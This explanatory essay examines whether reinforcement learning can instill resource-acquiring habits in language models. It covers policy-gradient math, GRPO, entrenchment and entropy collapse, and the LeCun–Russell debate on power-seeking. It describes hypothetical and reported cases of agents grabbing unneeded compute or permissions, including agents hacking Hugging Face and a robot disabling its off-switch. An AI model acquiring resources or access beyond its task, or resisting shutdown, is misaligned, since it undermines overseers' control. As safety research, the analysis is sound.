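# Can reinforcement learning install resource-acquiring habits in an AI model?

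## What is the claim, and where does it fit in the dispute over AI and power?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the system to make whatever it did on high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The claim is that such training could give a model a habit of gaining resources (computing power, money, passwords, permissions) even if nobody wanted the habit and the model never works out that resources would be useful to it.

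An imaginary coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text, attempts thousands of programming tasks in training and earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests. On some attempts it starts by requesting extra processors, and those attempts succeed slightly more often because the tests finish before time runs out. Training strengthens the behavior that came before the reward, including the opening request. Later, when a user asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake on a help page, it starts by requesting extra processors, even though it has no plan for them, because that is how it has learned to start a job.

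### How training shapes a language model

A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including text that forms a command to a computer. A *reward* is the number that a training process assigns to behavior and uses to change the policy. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt at a task, including every situation the model encountered and every action it took. The coding agent's trajectory might contain hundreds of commands and a single reward at the end.

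Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a language model. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can produce a great deal of information but is poor at giving users what they want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then drifts into text about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009.

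Developers then correct this with several further kinds of training, two of which use rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's score becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing it with a known answer or by running tests on the code. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives both methods the same objective:

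$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is a task, *y* is the model's response, π is the policy, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and *r* is the reward. Training adjusts θ to make the average reward as high as possible. If *r* depends only on the finished code, an attempt that took extra processors earns the same reward as one that produced the same code without them.

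The reward also arrives late. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a leading skeptic about AI takeover, uses board games to explain the difficulty. He says that a player finishes the whole game before learning whether a sequence of moves was good, and that reinforcement learning is about how to "attribute credit to individual moves going backward." Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) says training reinforces behaviors "associated with higher rewards," but the association need not be causal. Training can strengthen an action because it helped, or because it tended to appear in attempts that went well for other reasons.

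### The exchange of 2019

The public argument about whether AI systems would seek power has mostly concerned other mechanisms. In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. They wrote that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems had no need to evolve one, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They also pointed to other intelligent animals, such as Asian elephants. The females cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence.

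Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in a Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy decision problem in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, leaving the human alone gives an expected reward of 1 − *p* and pressing the button gives 1, so pressing is better for any *p* above zero. The behavior follows from the task, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or an instinct for self-preservation.

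Zador objected that a robot which attacks people risks retaliation, and LeCun objected that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. Both objections can be added to the same calculation. If attacking the human carries a chance *q* of losing the coffee anyway, pressing gives 1 − *q* and is worthwhile only when *q* is smaller than *p*. If the designer subtracts a penalty *c* for harming the human, pressing gives 1 − *c* and is worthwhile only when *c* is smaller than *p*, so a penalty of 1 or more removes the problem. Russell did not dispute that a known harm can carry a penalty, but he worried about harms the designer fails to list. Facebook, LeCun's employer, had stopped maximizing clicks, and Russell said this showed that it had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and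 corrected them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept.

LeCun made two other remarks in the thread that bear more directly on habits. He wrote that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives." An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. Otherwise, he asked, why don't solitary animals such as orangutans try to dominate? This is thin evidence, because an orangutan may have little to gain from dominating others, or may not plan far enough ahead to see the gain. The article LeCun wrote with Zador also mentions that male orangutans do sometimes fight over females.

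LeCun also said that the AI systems of the day were not autonomous. Their makers trained them to optimize an objective, and they then carried out the task "with no regards to the objective," so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. LeCun meant this as reassurance, and it has some force against Russell's scheming robot. But it is also a fair description of a habit. If a system has learned to take resources, it can take them without departing from what it learned.

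Alex Turner, who has worked on the mathematics of power-seeking and writes as TurnTrout, later judged the whole debate confused. He noticed a logical error in the article's subtitle, since even if evolution produces a survival instinct, a system that never evolved could still have one. He also thought the participants should have been estimating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal or, on a different account of the danger, how likely it is that a system *learns* to seek power. Russell's arithmetic establishes the best policy in one small problem, but not whether training would produce that policy or another that also gathers power.

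### Three routes to acquisitive behavior

An *evolved drive* is a motive present in a species because ancestors that had it left more descendants. A hoarding animal need not understand winter. This is the route that LeCun and Zador had in mind, and they were right that no language model has ancestors in that sense. (Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will act on competing AI systems concerns populations of models, where the habit claim concerns the training of one.)

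A *planned subgoal* is something an agent pursues because it has worked out that it serves a further goal. Russell restated the case for it in his reply to the skeptics, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, writing that a machine will have such motives even if we don't build them in, "as subgoals of any objective we do build in." To plan this way, an agent must be able to foresee what resources would do for it. It also has no reason to keep pursuing the subgoal once it has achieved the further goal. As LeCun pointed out in the thread, a robot that has delivered the coffee no longer has a reason to protect itself.

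A *reinforced habit* of acquiring resources requires a training history in which gaining resources came before rewarded success often enough to be strengthened. It doesn't require ancestors or foresight. The objection that AI did not evolve therefore doesn't rule it out, because the habit would come from training on rewards. Russell's reply doesn't establish that such habits form, because his robot acquires power by calculating, and a model could have the habit even if it planned poorly. LeCun's point about weak subgoals doesn't apply either, because a habit is not a subgoal. If ready-made behavior is stronger than behavior an agent has to derive, that might be a reason for more concern, though nothing in the thread shows that a reinforced habit would be as strong as an instinct.

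LeCun accepts that a machine could have something like drives. In 2025 he proposed building in fixed objectives such as subservience and empathy, as the machine equivalent of animal instincts, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. But LeCun doubts that dangerous drives would arise without anyone intending them. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported his view of a series of incidents that included OpenAI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed enclosures. He may well be right about those cases, but how a model responds to a request also depends on what its training has strengthened, so the wording of the request can't fully explain what the model does.

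In the wider argument, the reinforced habit usually appears alongside the planned subgoal. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, summarizes the pessimists' case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. They argue that a model trained on many tasks where gaining power helps may acquire either "an inherent tendency to seek power" or a tendency to reason its way to power on each new task. The first is close to a reinforced habit, and the second produces planned subgoals. Amodei rejects the argument as a proof that disaster is inevitable because, in his experience, people have repeatedly failed to predict how a model will generalize from millions of training environments. This objection applies to habits as much as to plans, since a model that learned to request processors in coding tasks might do so only in coding tasks.

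Amodei also describes a source of power-seeking other than reward. In pretraining, models learn many humanlike characters from text, including rebellious machines from science fiction, and a model might seek power because it has taken on such a character. Anyone who finds a power-seeking model therefore has to check whether it behaved that way before reinforcement learning began.

### What counts as an acquisitive habit

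An *acquisitive habit* is a model's learned tendency to gain or keep resources without working out what they are for. Resources here means anything that widens what a model can do later, such as computing power, storage, money, login credentials and permissions. The definition covers the behavior and where it came from. It leaves open whether the model wants anything, because a definition that relied on greed or ambition would invite the objection in the subtitle of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that tales of AI that commandeers resources "say more about us" than about language models.

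Much ordinary behavior falls outside the definition. A coding agent that requests eight processors because the job needs eight has no acquisitive habit, however often it does so. The same is true of an agent that stockpiles because its user told it to, or one that sends the same request a thousand times because of a software fault. An agent that takes a spare because it has estimated that the first might fail is pursuing a planned subgoal, even if the estimate is bad. The telling cases are those in which a model takes a resource that is plainly useless for the task, despite having the information to see this, and does so more often than it did before reinforcement learning. Purpose-built tests are needed to distinguish these cases from bad planning, because the two can look identical from outside.

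*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example from a video game. The researchers trained agents in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers moved the agents to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward.

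This behavior looks like an acquisitive habit, because the agents kept gathering a resource that used to precede reward after they had no more use for it. It is less clear that the process inside the network fits the definition. The agents had never met a surplus of keys, so they may have had no way to tell that the extra ones were useless, and the experiment did not examine whether the network was wrongly predicting that more keys would lead to more chests. The agents were also small networks playing one game. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what keys are for, and could in principle recognize that it has enough.

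## How does a policy-gradient update strengthen the behavior that came before a reward?

Whether a network keeps gathering keys or requesting processors depends first on how its training program changes it after a reward. For language models, the program usually uses a *policy gradient* method, which raises the probability of the actions taken in proportion to how much better than expected the outcome was. Williams (1992) gave the basic rule and named it REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

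### The basic rule

Suppose a policy with adjustable numbers θ produces the trajectory τ with probability *P*(τ; θ), and that trajectory earns the reward *R*(τ). The expected reward is the average over all possible trajectories:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau;\theta)\,R(\tau)$$

Training should move θ in the direction that raises *J* fastest, which is the gradient ∇*J*. Nobody can add up every possible trajectory, so the program needs to estimate the gradient from the attempts that the model actually makes. A fact from calculus allows this. The derivative of log *P* is the derivative of *P* divided by *P*, so ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, and therefore

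$$\nabla J = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau;\theta)\,\nabla \log P(\tau;\theta)\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla \log P(\tau;\theta)\,R(\tau)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over attempts, and a sample of attempts can estimate it.

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting situation, the probability that the policy gives to each action, and the probability of each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and θ appears only in the policy's terms, so the others drop out. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a course for newcomers to the field, works through these steps and arrives at

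$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Big]$$

where *s* is the situation and *a* the action at step *t*. Each term ∇log π is the change to the network that would make that action more likely in that situation. The program multiplies each of these changes by the reward for the whole attempt, adds them up and takes a small step. If the coding agent requests extra processors and its code later passes the tests, the request has the same multiplier as the line that fixed the bug.

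When every reward is positive, this rule pushes up everything the model tries and relies on better actions getting bigger pushes. That works on average but is very noisy. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the reward. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so the changes ∇log π cancel when averaged over the policy's own choices, and subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected update as it was. The usual baseline is the average reward that the policy earns from that situation. What remains is the *advantage*:

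$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *Q* is the expected reward if the model takes action *a* and then acts as usual, and *V* is the expected reward if it acts as usual from the start. The update does not strengthen an action whose expected reward is no higher than usual.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Someone has to estimate that average. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers of reasoning models have since adopted. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

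$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts. In a smaller example, suppose a coding model makes eight attempts. Six pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and two fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −1.73. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt is given that attempt's advantage.

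GRPO also has two ways of limiting how much the model changes. The program often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, and a *clip* stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far, commonly by 20 percent, from its value when the model made the attempt. A separate penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began.

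### Credit for steps that did not help

An action can't cause a reward that came before it, so the program can safely ignore earlier rewards when it decides how much to reinforce that action. In the words of OpenAI's course, agents should reinforce actions only "on the basis of their consequences." But when a single reward comes at the end, every action precedes it, so there are no earlier rewards to ignore. Williams found the version of REINFORCE for such tasks especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame "uniformly over all past times."

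For a step that makes no difference, credit and blame cancel on average. Suppose that three of the eight coding attempts opened by requesting extra processors, and that the request had no effect on the tests. The net push on the request is the sum of those three attempts' advantages. If the two failures fell at random among the eight attempts, there are 56 equally likely ways for the three requesting attempts to have turned out:

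| Requesting attempts that failed | Chance | Net push on the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 in 56 | +1.73 |
| One | 30 in 56 | −0.58 |
| Two | 6 in 56 | −2.89 |

The weighted average of the updates is exactly zero, but each individual update is nonzero. In 36 percent of such groups, the program strengthens a useless request as if it had helped.

Over thousands of updates, these errors mostly cancel out. But each update also changes the policy that makes the next attempts, so an early accident can reinforce itself. Williams discusses a simple rule for a policy with two actions. If a reward follows an action, the policy shifts toward that action, and otherwise it doesn't change. The policy always ends up choosing the same action every time, and occasionally it is the worse one, even though the average change at every step favors the better one. He compares this to a random walk that stops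 when it reaches either of two barriers. If both actions are equally likely to be rewarded, the average change is zero, so an action's chance of becoming permanent equals its starting probability. In one run out of ten, a model would end up always making a useless request that it initially made 10 percent of the time. Real training runs stop long before the policy becomes fixed and use baselines to reduce noise, so this figure is not an estimate for a language model.

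More data doesn't remove every kind of misplaced credit. Suppose that when the coding agent opens with a request for processors, it then tends to work like a careful engineer and check its code more thoroughly. The processors don't help, but the request's true advantage is still positive, because *Q* is the expected return if the model continues to behave as it does now. Training will strengthen the request as long as careful checking tends to follow it. An update can also change the model's behavior in other situations, because the same parameters shape its behavior in many of them.

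Developers can also assign credit step by step. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning. Each score is measured relative to the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of these relative scores for its own step and all later ones. This helps to locate a mistake, but a request made at the start is still credited for every good step that follows.

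The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a similar idea about animals in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and they began repeating particular movements. He concluded that food strengthens whatever a bird happens to be doing when the food arrives, "presumably because of the temporal relation only."

The birds turned out to be poor evidence for accidental strengthening. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and found two kinds of behavior, one just after each feeding and another that began later and lasted until the next. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes a bird whose most frequent response just before food abruptly gave way to pecking at the wall, which had been rare. The other five birds changed similarly. On Skinner's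 account, the frequent response should have grown stronger. Different birds also settled on much the same movements, although accidental strengthening should have given each bird its own. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) discuss the alternative that such responses are built from parts of the birds' natural reaction to food.

So the pigeons illustrate the idea of accidental credit better than they prove it. The comparison with GRPO also fails on one point, since the food came every time. With equal rewards there are no advantages, and a group-relative update would have taught the birds nothing. (Researchers have since trained language models on random rewards, which is a closer test.)

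### Gathering supplies first

Now suppose the early step does help. With probability *p*, an agent gathers supplies before a task; otherwise, it starts the task directly. Its average reward is 0.8 if it gathers supplies first and 0.5 if it doesn't, a gap Δ of 0.3. The network gives each action a score, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The average reward is 0.5 + 0.3*p*, so the advantage of gathering is (1 − *p*)Δ. This advantage shrinks as gathering becomes common, because the average reward approaches the reward for gathering. Gathering also occurs in only a fraction *p* of attempts, so the expected push on its score is *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, and the score for starting directly gets an equal push downward. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) note that this update has the same form as the replicator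 equation, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population.

The difference between the scores therefore grows at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*)Δ. The softmax multiplies by *p*(1 − *p*) again, because a change in scores barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. Under plain gradient ascent,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

where *t* is training time measured in units of the step size.

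| Probability of gathering | Reward gap Δ | Rate of change of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.3 | +0.005 |
| 0.50 | +0.3 | +0.0375 |
| 0.95 | +0.3 | +0.0014 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.1 | −0.0005 |
| 0.50 | −0.1 | −0.0125 |

The habit grows slowly at first, speeds up as the agent samples it more often, and slows again once there is little left to learn. Integrating the equation gives about 64 units of time for the habit to grow from 10 to 95 percent.

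Now suppose the agent becomes good enough at the task to do without supplies, and the two rewards become equal. The expected update falls to zero but does not reverse, so the agent keeps gathering on 95 percent of attempts. If gathering then becomes slightly worse than starting directly (Δ = −0.1), the habit weakens, but at first about 28 times more slowly than it would have at *p* = 0.5. Falling to 50 percent takes about 124 units from 95 percent and would take more than 500 from 99 percent.

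*Entrenchment* is the tendency of behavior that has become common to resist change. The agent samples the common behavior often and its alternatives rarely, so training produces little evidence that an alternative has become better, and unlearning is slow. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, an agent that gathers on 95 percent of attempts will gather on all eight about two-thirds of the time. The advantages in such a group add up to zero, so if the attempts are equally long, the group has no net effect on the decision to gather, however low the reward for gathering has become. Larger groups help a good deal, since only about 4 percent of groups of 64 would lack an alternative.

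*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the softmax policy gradient in a coin-matching game where the opponent showed heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails after that. The learner was slow to switch because its probability of choosing tails was low by then, which scaled down the update for tails. When the game included a third action that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, even with a carefully chosen step size. An algorithm without the scaling factor adapted quickly. This kind of entrenchment therefore comes partly from the update rule, and developers could in principle use a different one.

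The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring, because a behavior that starts out very rare may never become common during a training run, even if it helps earn reward, and good habits become entrenched just as bad ones do. The numbers don't carry over to a language model, because its network shares parameters across situations, GRPO rescales the rewards, and the usual optimizers adjust the step sizes.

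### The loss of exploration

Language models in training do become much more uniform. Researchers track this with *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In the supplies example, entropy is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.20 when *p* is 0.95, and 0 when the agent always makes the same choice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO. Its average entropy per token began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 updates and soon came close to zero, a decline researchers call *entropy collapse*.

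Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, showed that entropy falls when the actions with high advantages are mostly ones the model already favors. Strengthening a rare action that works raises entropy, as when gathering rises from 10 to 50 percent in the supplies example. In their experiments, entropy nearly always fell. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, likewise traced the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy fell further when the training data was less varied, and it also fell, though by less, on kinds of prompt that the training had not covered. The trained model became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

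Researchers disagree about how much the collapse in entropy limits performance. Cui and colleagues fitted a formula relating performance *R* to entropy, *R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*, in which performance rises as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling when none is left. This formula now looks too general. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a competition math test rose higher than it did without the intervention. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods at two model sizes in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* and found that entropy did not reliably track accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71 percent of a standard set of math problems.

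Yu and colleagues argue that a fall in average entropy can mean that a model has dropped errors, settled on one way of wording a solution, or lost valid strategies. Only the last narrows what the model can do. Every trained model they could assess had lost some of its range of correct strategies, though they trained each version only once. Average entropy is therefore a poor way to detect acquisitive habits. The decision to request processors may take up a handful of tokens among thousands, so it could become fixed while the average still looked normal.

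One of their training runs failed in a way that resembles entrenchment. The model's accuracy dropped from 60.8 percent to 0.2 percent within 400 updates, as its answers ran on to the length limit and it stopped putting final answers in the required form. It never recovered, because nearly every attempt now failed, so most groups of attempts had no differences in reward and gave the updates almost no signal. The bad behavior persisted without reward because the model had almost stopped producing anything better.

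A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so a model that has stopped using a strategy may still be able to produce it. But a developer who wants training to bring the strategy back has to get the model to try it.

### Keeping alternatives alive

The oldest countermeasure is an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability across actions. Williams mentions using one in 1991 work with Jing Peng. With a bonus of weight α, the supplies agent settles where the log-odds of gathering, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal Δ/α. If α is 0.1, the agent gathers on 95 percent of attempts while the gap Δ is 0.3, returns to 50 percent if the gap disappears, and falls to 27 percent if gathering becomes worse by 0.1. The bonus keeps the habit from lasting indefinitely after it stops being useful, although the return can still be slow.

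At any given point, most of the many tokens a language model can choose are nonsense, and an entropy bonus favors them as much as the sensible ones. Xu and colleagues warn that the bonus can grow strong enough to outweigh the reward. Jin and colleagues got better results with a bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a threshold. According to *STARE* (2026), making the model sample more randomly delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

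Other methods change the updates. The usual 20 percent clip lets a token with a probability of 1 percent rise only to 1.2 percent from one batch, while a token at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 percent, which prevented the collapse in entropy in their experiments. Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using their methods in a training library, reports that one of them kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did and raised average math scores by 2 points on a smaller model and by about 6 on a larger one.

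The penalty for leaving a reference model pulls the policy back toward that model's behavior rather than toward randomness. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With a penalty of weight β, the supplies agent settles where its log-odds of gathering equal the reference model's log-odds plus Δ/β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. If that value applied here, an agent that began by gathering on 10 percent of attempts would still reach 99.5 percent while the gap Δ was 0.3, so the penalty would hardly keep the habit from forming. Once the gap disappeared, the penalty would slowly bring the agent back to 10 percent.

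The penalty's effect therefore depends heavily on which model serves as the reference. In the repeated version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the program replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each round. If the agent gathers on 95 percent of its attempts by then, the penalty will pull it toward the habit. Even if gathering then earned 0.1 less than starting directly, the agent would still settle into gathering on about 61 percent of its attempts.

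## Is that update a form of natural selection?

Biologists describe selection among competing types with the *replicator equation*. If type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a population and has fitness *f*ᵢ, meaning its rate of reproduction, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j p_j f_j$$

A type spreads when its fitness is above average, declines when it is below, and stays at zero if it has no members. This closely resembles a policy gradient. If *p*ᵢ is the probability a policy assigns to an action and *f*ᵢ is the action's expected reward, the term in brackets is the advantage. Bouteiller and colleagues describe a single policy-gradient agent as an evolving population of simpler agents, each of which always takes the same action.

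The match is exact for one kind of gradient, but only approximate for the kind that developers normally use.

### Two kinds of gradient

Let *y*ᵢ be the score that a softmax policy gives to action *i*. When the scores change, the probabilities follow:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(\frac{dy_i}{dt} - \sum_j p_j \frac{dy_j}{dt}\Big)$$

This becomes the replicator equation if each score rises at a rate equal to its action's reward *r*ᵢ. Plain gradient ascent instead raises each score at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the average reward. The softmax then multiplies by the probability *p*ᵢ again, as in the supplies example.

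*Natural-gradient* ascent removes the extra factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, whereas plain gradient ascent measures it by how much the scores change. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix *F*, which for a softmax policy is diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ. The plain gradient equals *F* times the list of rewards, so multiplying by the inverse leaves the rewards themselves (plus a constant that doesn't affect the softmax). Each score then rises at the rate *r*ᵢ, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. Hennes and colleagues proved that the algorithm that adapted quickly in the coin-matching game applies a natural gradient to the policy's output and an ordinary gradient to the rest of the network.

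For the agent in that example, the replicator equation gives a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where the plain gradient gave 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²Δ. With the same reward gap of 0.3:

| Probability of gathering | Replicator equation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.00006 |
| 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

A developer could close the gap in any one row by changing the step size, but not in all rows at once. The plain gradient therefore entrenches habits more than natural selection would. If the step sizes are set so that both rules are equally fast at 50 percent, unlearning a slightly harmful habit (Δ = −0.1) from 99 to 50 percent takes about 92 units of time under the replicator equation and more than 500 under the plain gradient.

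GRPO falls between the replicator equation and the plain gradient. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived its equation for a model whose answers are either right or wrong. With an error-free grader, the probability of a wrong answer, *p*, changes in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) raised to the power 3/2, compared with 1 for the replicator equation and 2 for the plain gradient. GRPO's exponent is lower than the plain gradient's because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Rad and colleagues recover the replicator equation by penalizing each step for moving away from the current policy, whereas the usual KL penalty measures distance from a reference copy. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) likewise treats the replicator equation as an "idealized simplification" of what standard updates do.

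The noise in training also resembles genetic drift, in which a gene variant that doesn't affect fitness spreads or disappears by chance. The variant's probability of taking over the population equals its starting share. The same was true of the useless request under the simple rule that Williams discussed. Rad and colleagues compare drift to the errors GRPO makes because it samples only a few attempts. The size of these errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

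### What a shared equation establishes

Economists had connected learning with the replicator equation by the 1990s. In Cross learning, a rule named after John Cross, who studied it in 1973, an agent takes an action, receives a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, and moves a fraction α*u* of the way toward always taking that action. The probability of action *i*, *p*ᵢ, rises by α*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) when the agent chooses it and falls by α*u*ⱼ*p*ᵢ when the agent chooses another action *j*. Averaged over the agent's choices, the change is α*p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*), which is the replicator equation again. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997), Börgers and Sarin proved that a learning model of this family follows the equation when its steps become very small, and said that this gave evolutionary game theory "a non-biological interpretation."

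The two derivations rely on different idealizations. The biological one assumes a very large population, so that chance averages out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the learning one requires a very small learning rate. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, argues that these idealizations differ so much that the biological and learning versions represent different mechanisms, even though they share a formula. The difference can matter in practice, because real training takes steps of finite size. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares a biological model, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With larger steps, their behavior could differ drastically, even in games with two players and two actions.

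An even broader identity connects evolution with machine learning. The *Price equation* divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the trait and *w* is fitness relative to the average. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures how offspring differ from their parents. Suppose half the birds in a flock store 10 seeds and half store 20, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. Selection raises the average by one seed. If every offspring stores half a seed less than its parent did, the average rises by half a seed overall.

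In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) applies the same bookkeeping to the parameters of a learning system. He writes any update as a force multiplied by a metric, plus bias and noise. In natural selection, the force is the slope of fitness against the trait, and the metric is the variation in the population. In gradient descent, the force is the slope of performance, and the metric is a constant. Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, adds momentum and rescales each parameter's step.

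This law is a way of dividing up change, and Frank says it is "not an empirical hypothesis." It also covers Newton's method, a standard technique for finding the maximum of a function. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, points out that the replicator equation is formally similar to Bayesian inference. In discrete generations, a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Replacing share with probability and fitness with likelihood gives Bayes' rule. A spam filter can use Bayes' rule, and this similarity to natural selection is no reason to expect the filter to acquire resources.

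The shared mathematics lets researchers carry over theorems where the idealizations hold, but it can't show that training will produce acquisitive models, because the equation takes the rewards as given. If leaving spare processors alone earns more reward, restraint spreads under the same equation.

Rad and colleagues tested one prediction from their version by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, using a grader with deliberately introduced errors. The model improved as long as the grader passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and got worse when it passed incorrect ones more often. This fits the theory, but almost any method that strengthens rewarded behavior would give the same result.

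### Selecting Alice

In a more revealing experiment, training selects among whole patterns of behavior. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, began with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question. They then wrote example responses for two characters, each starting with the character's name. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite.

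The researchers first trained the model to imitate 1,500 of these responses, half from each character. It learned to answer as Alice and as Bob about equally often, whichever label it saw. They then used GRPO on 480 questions, all labeled A, and rewarded only correct answers, regardless of the name.

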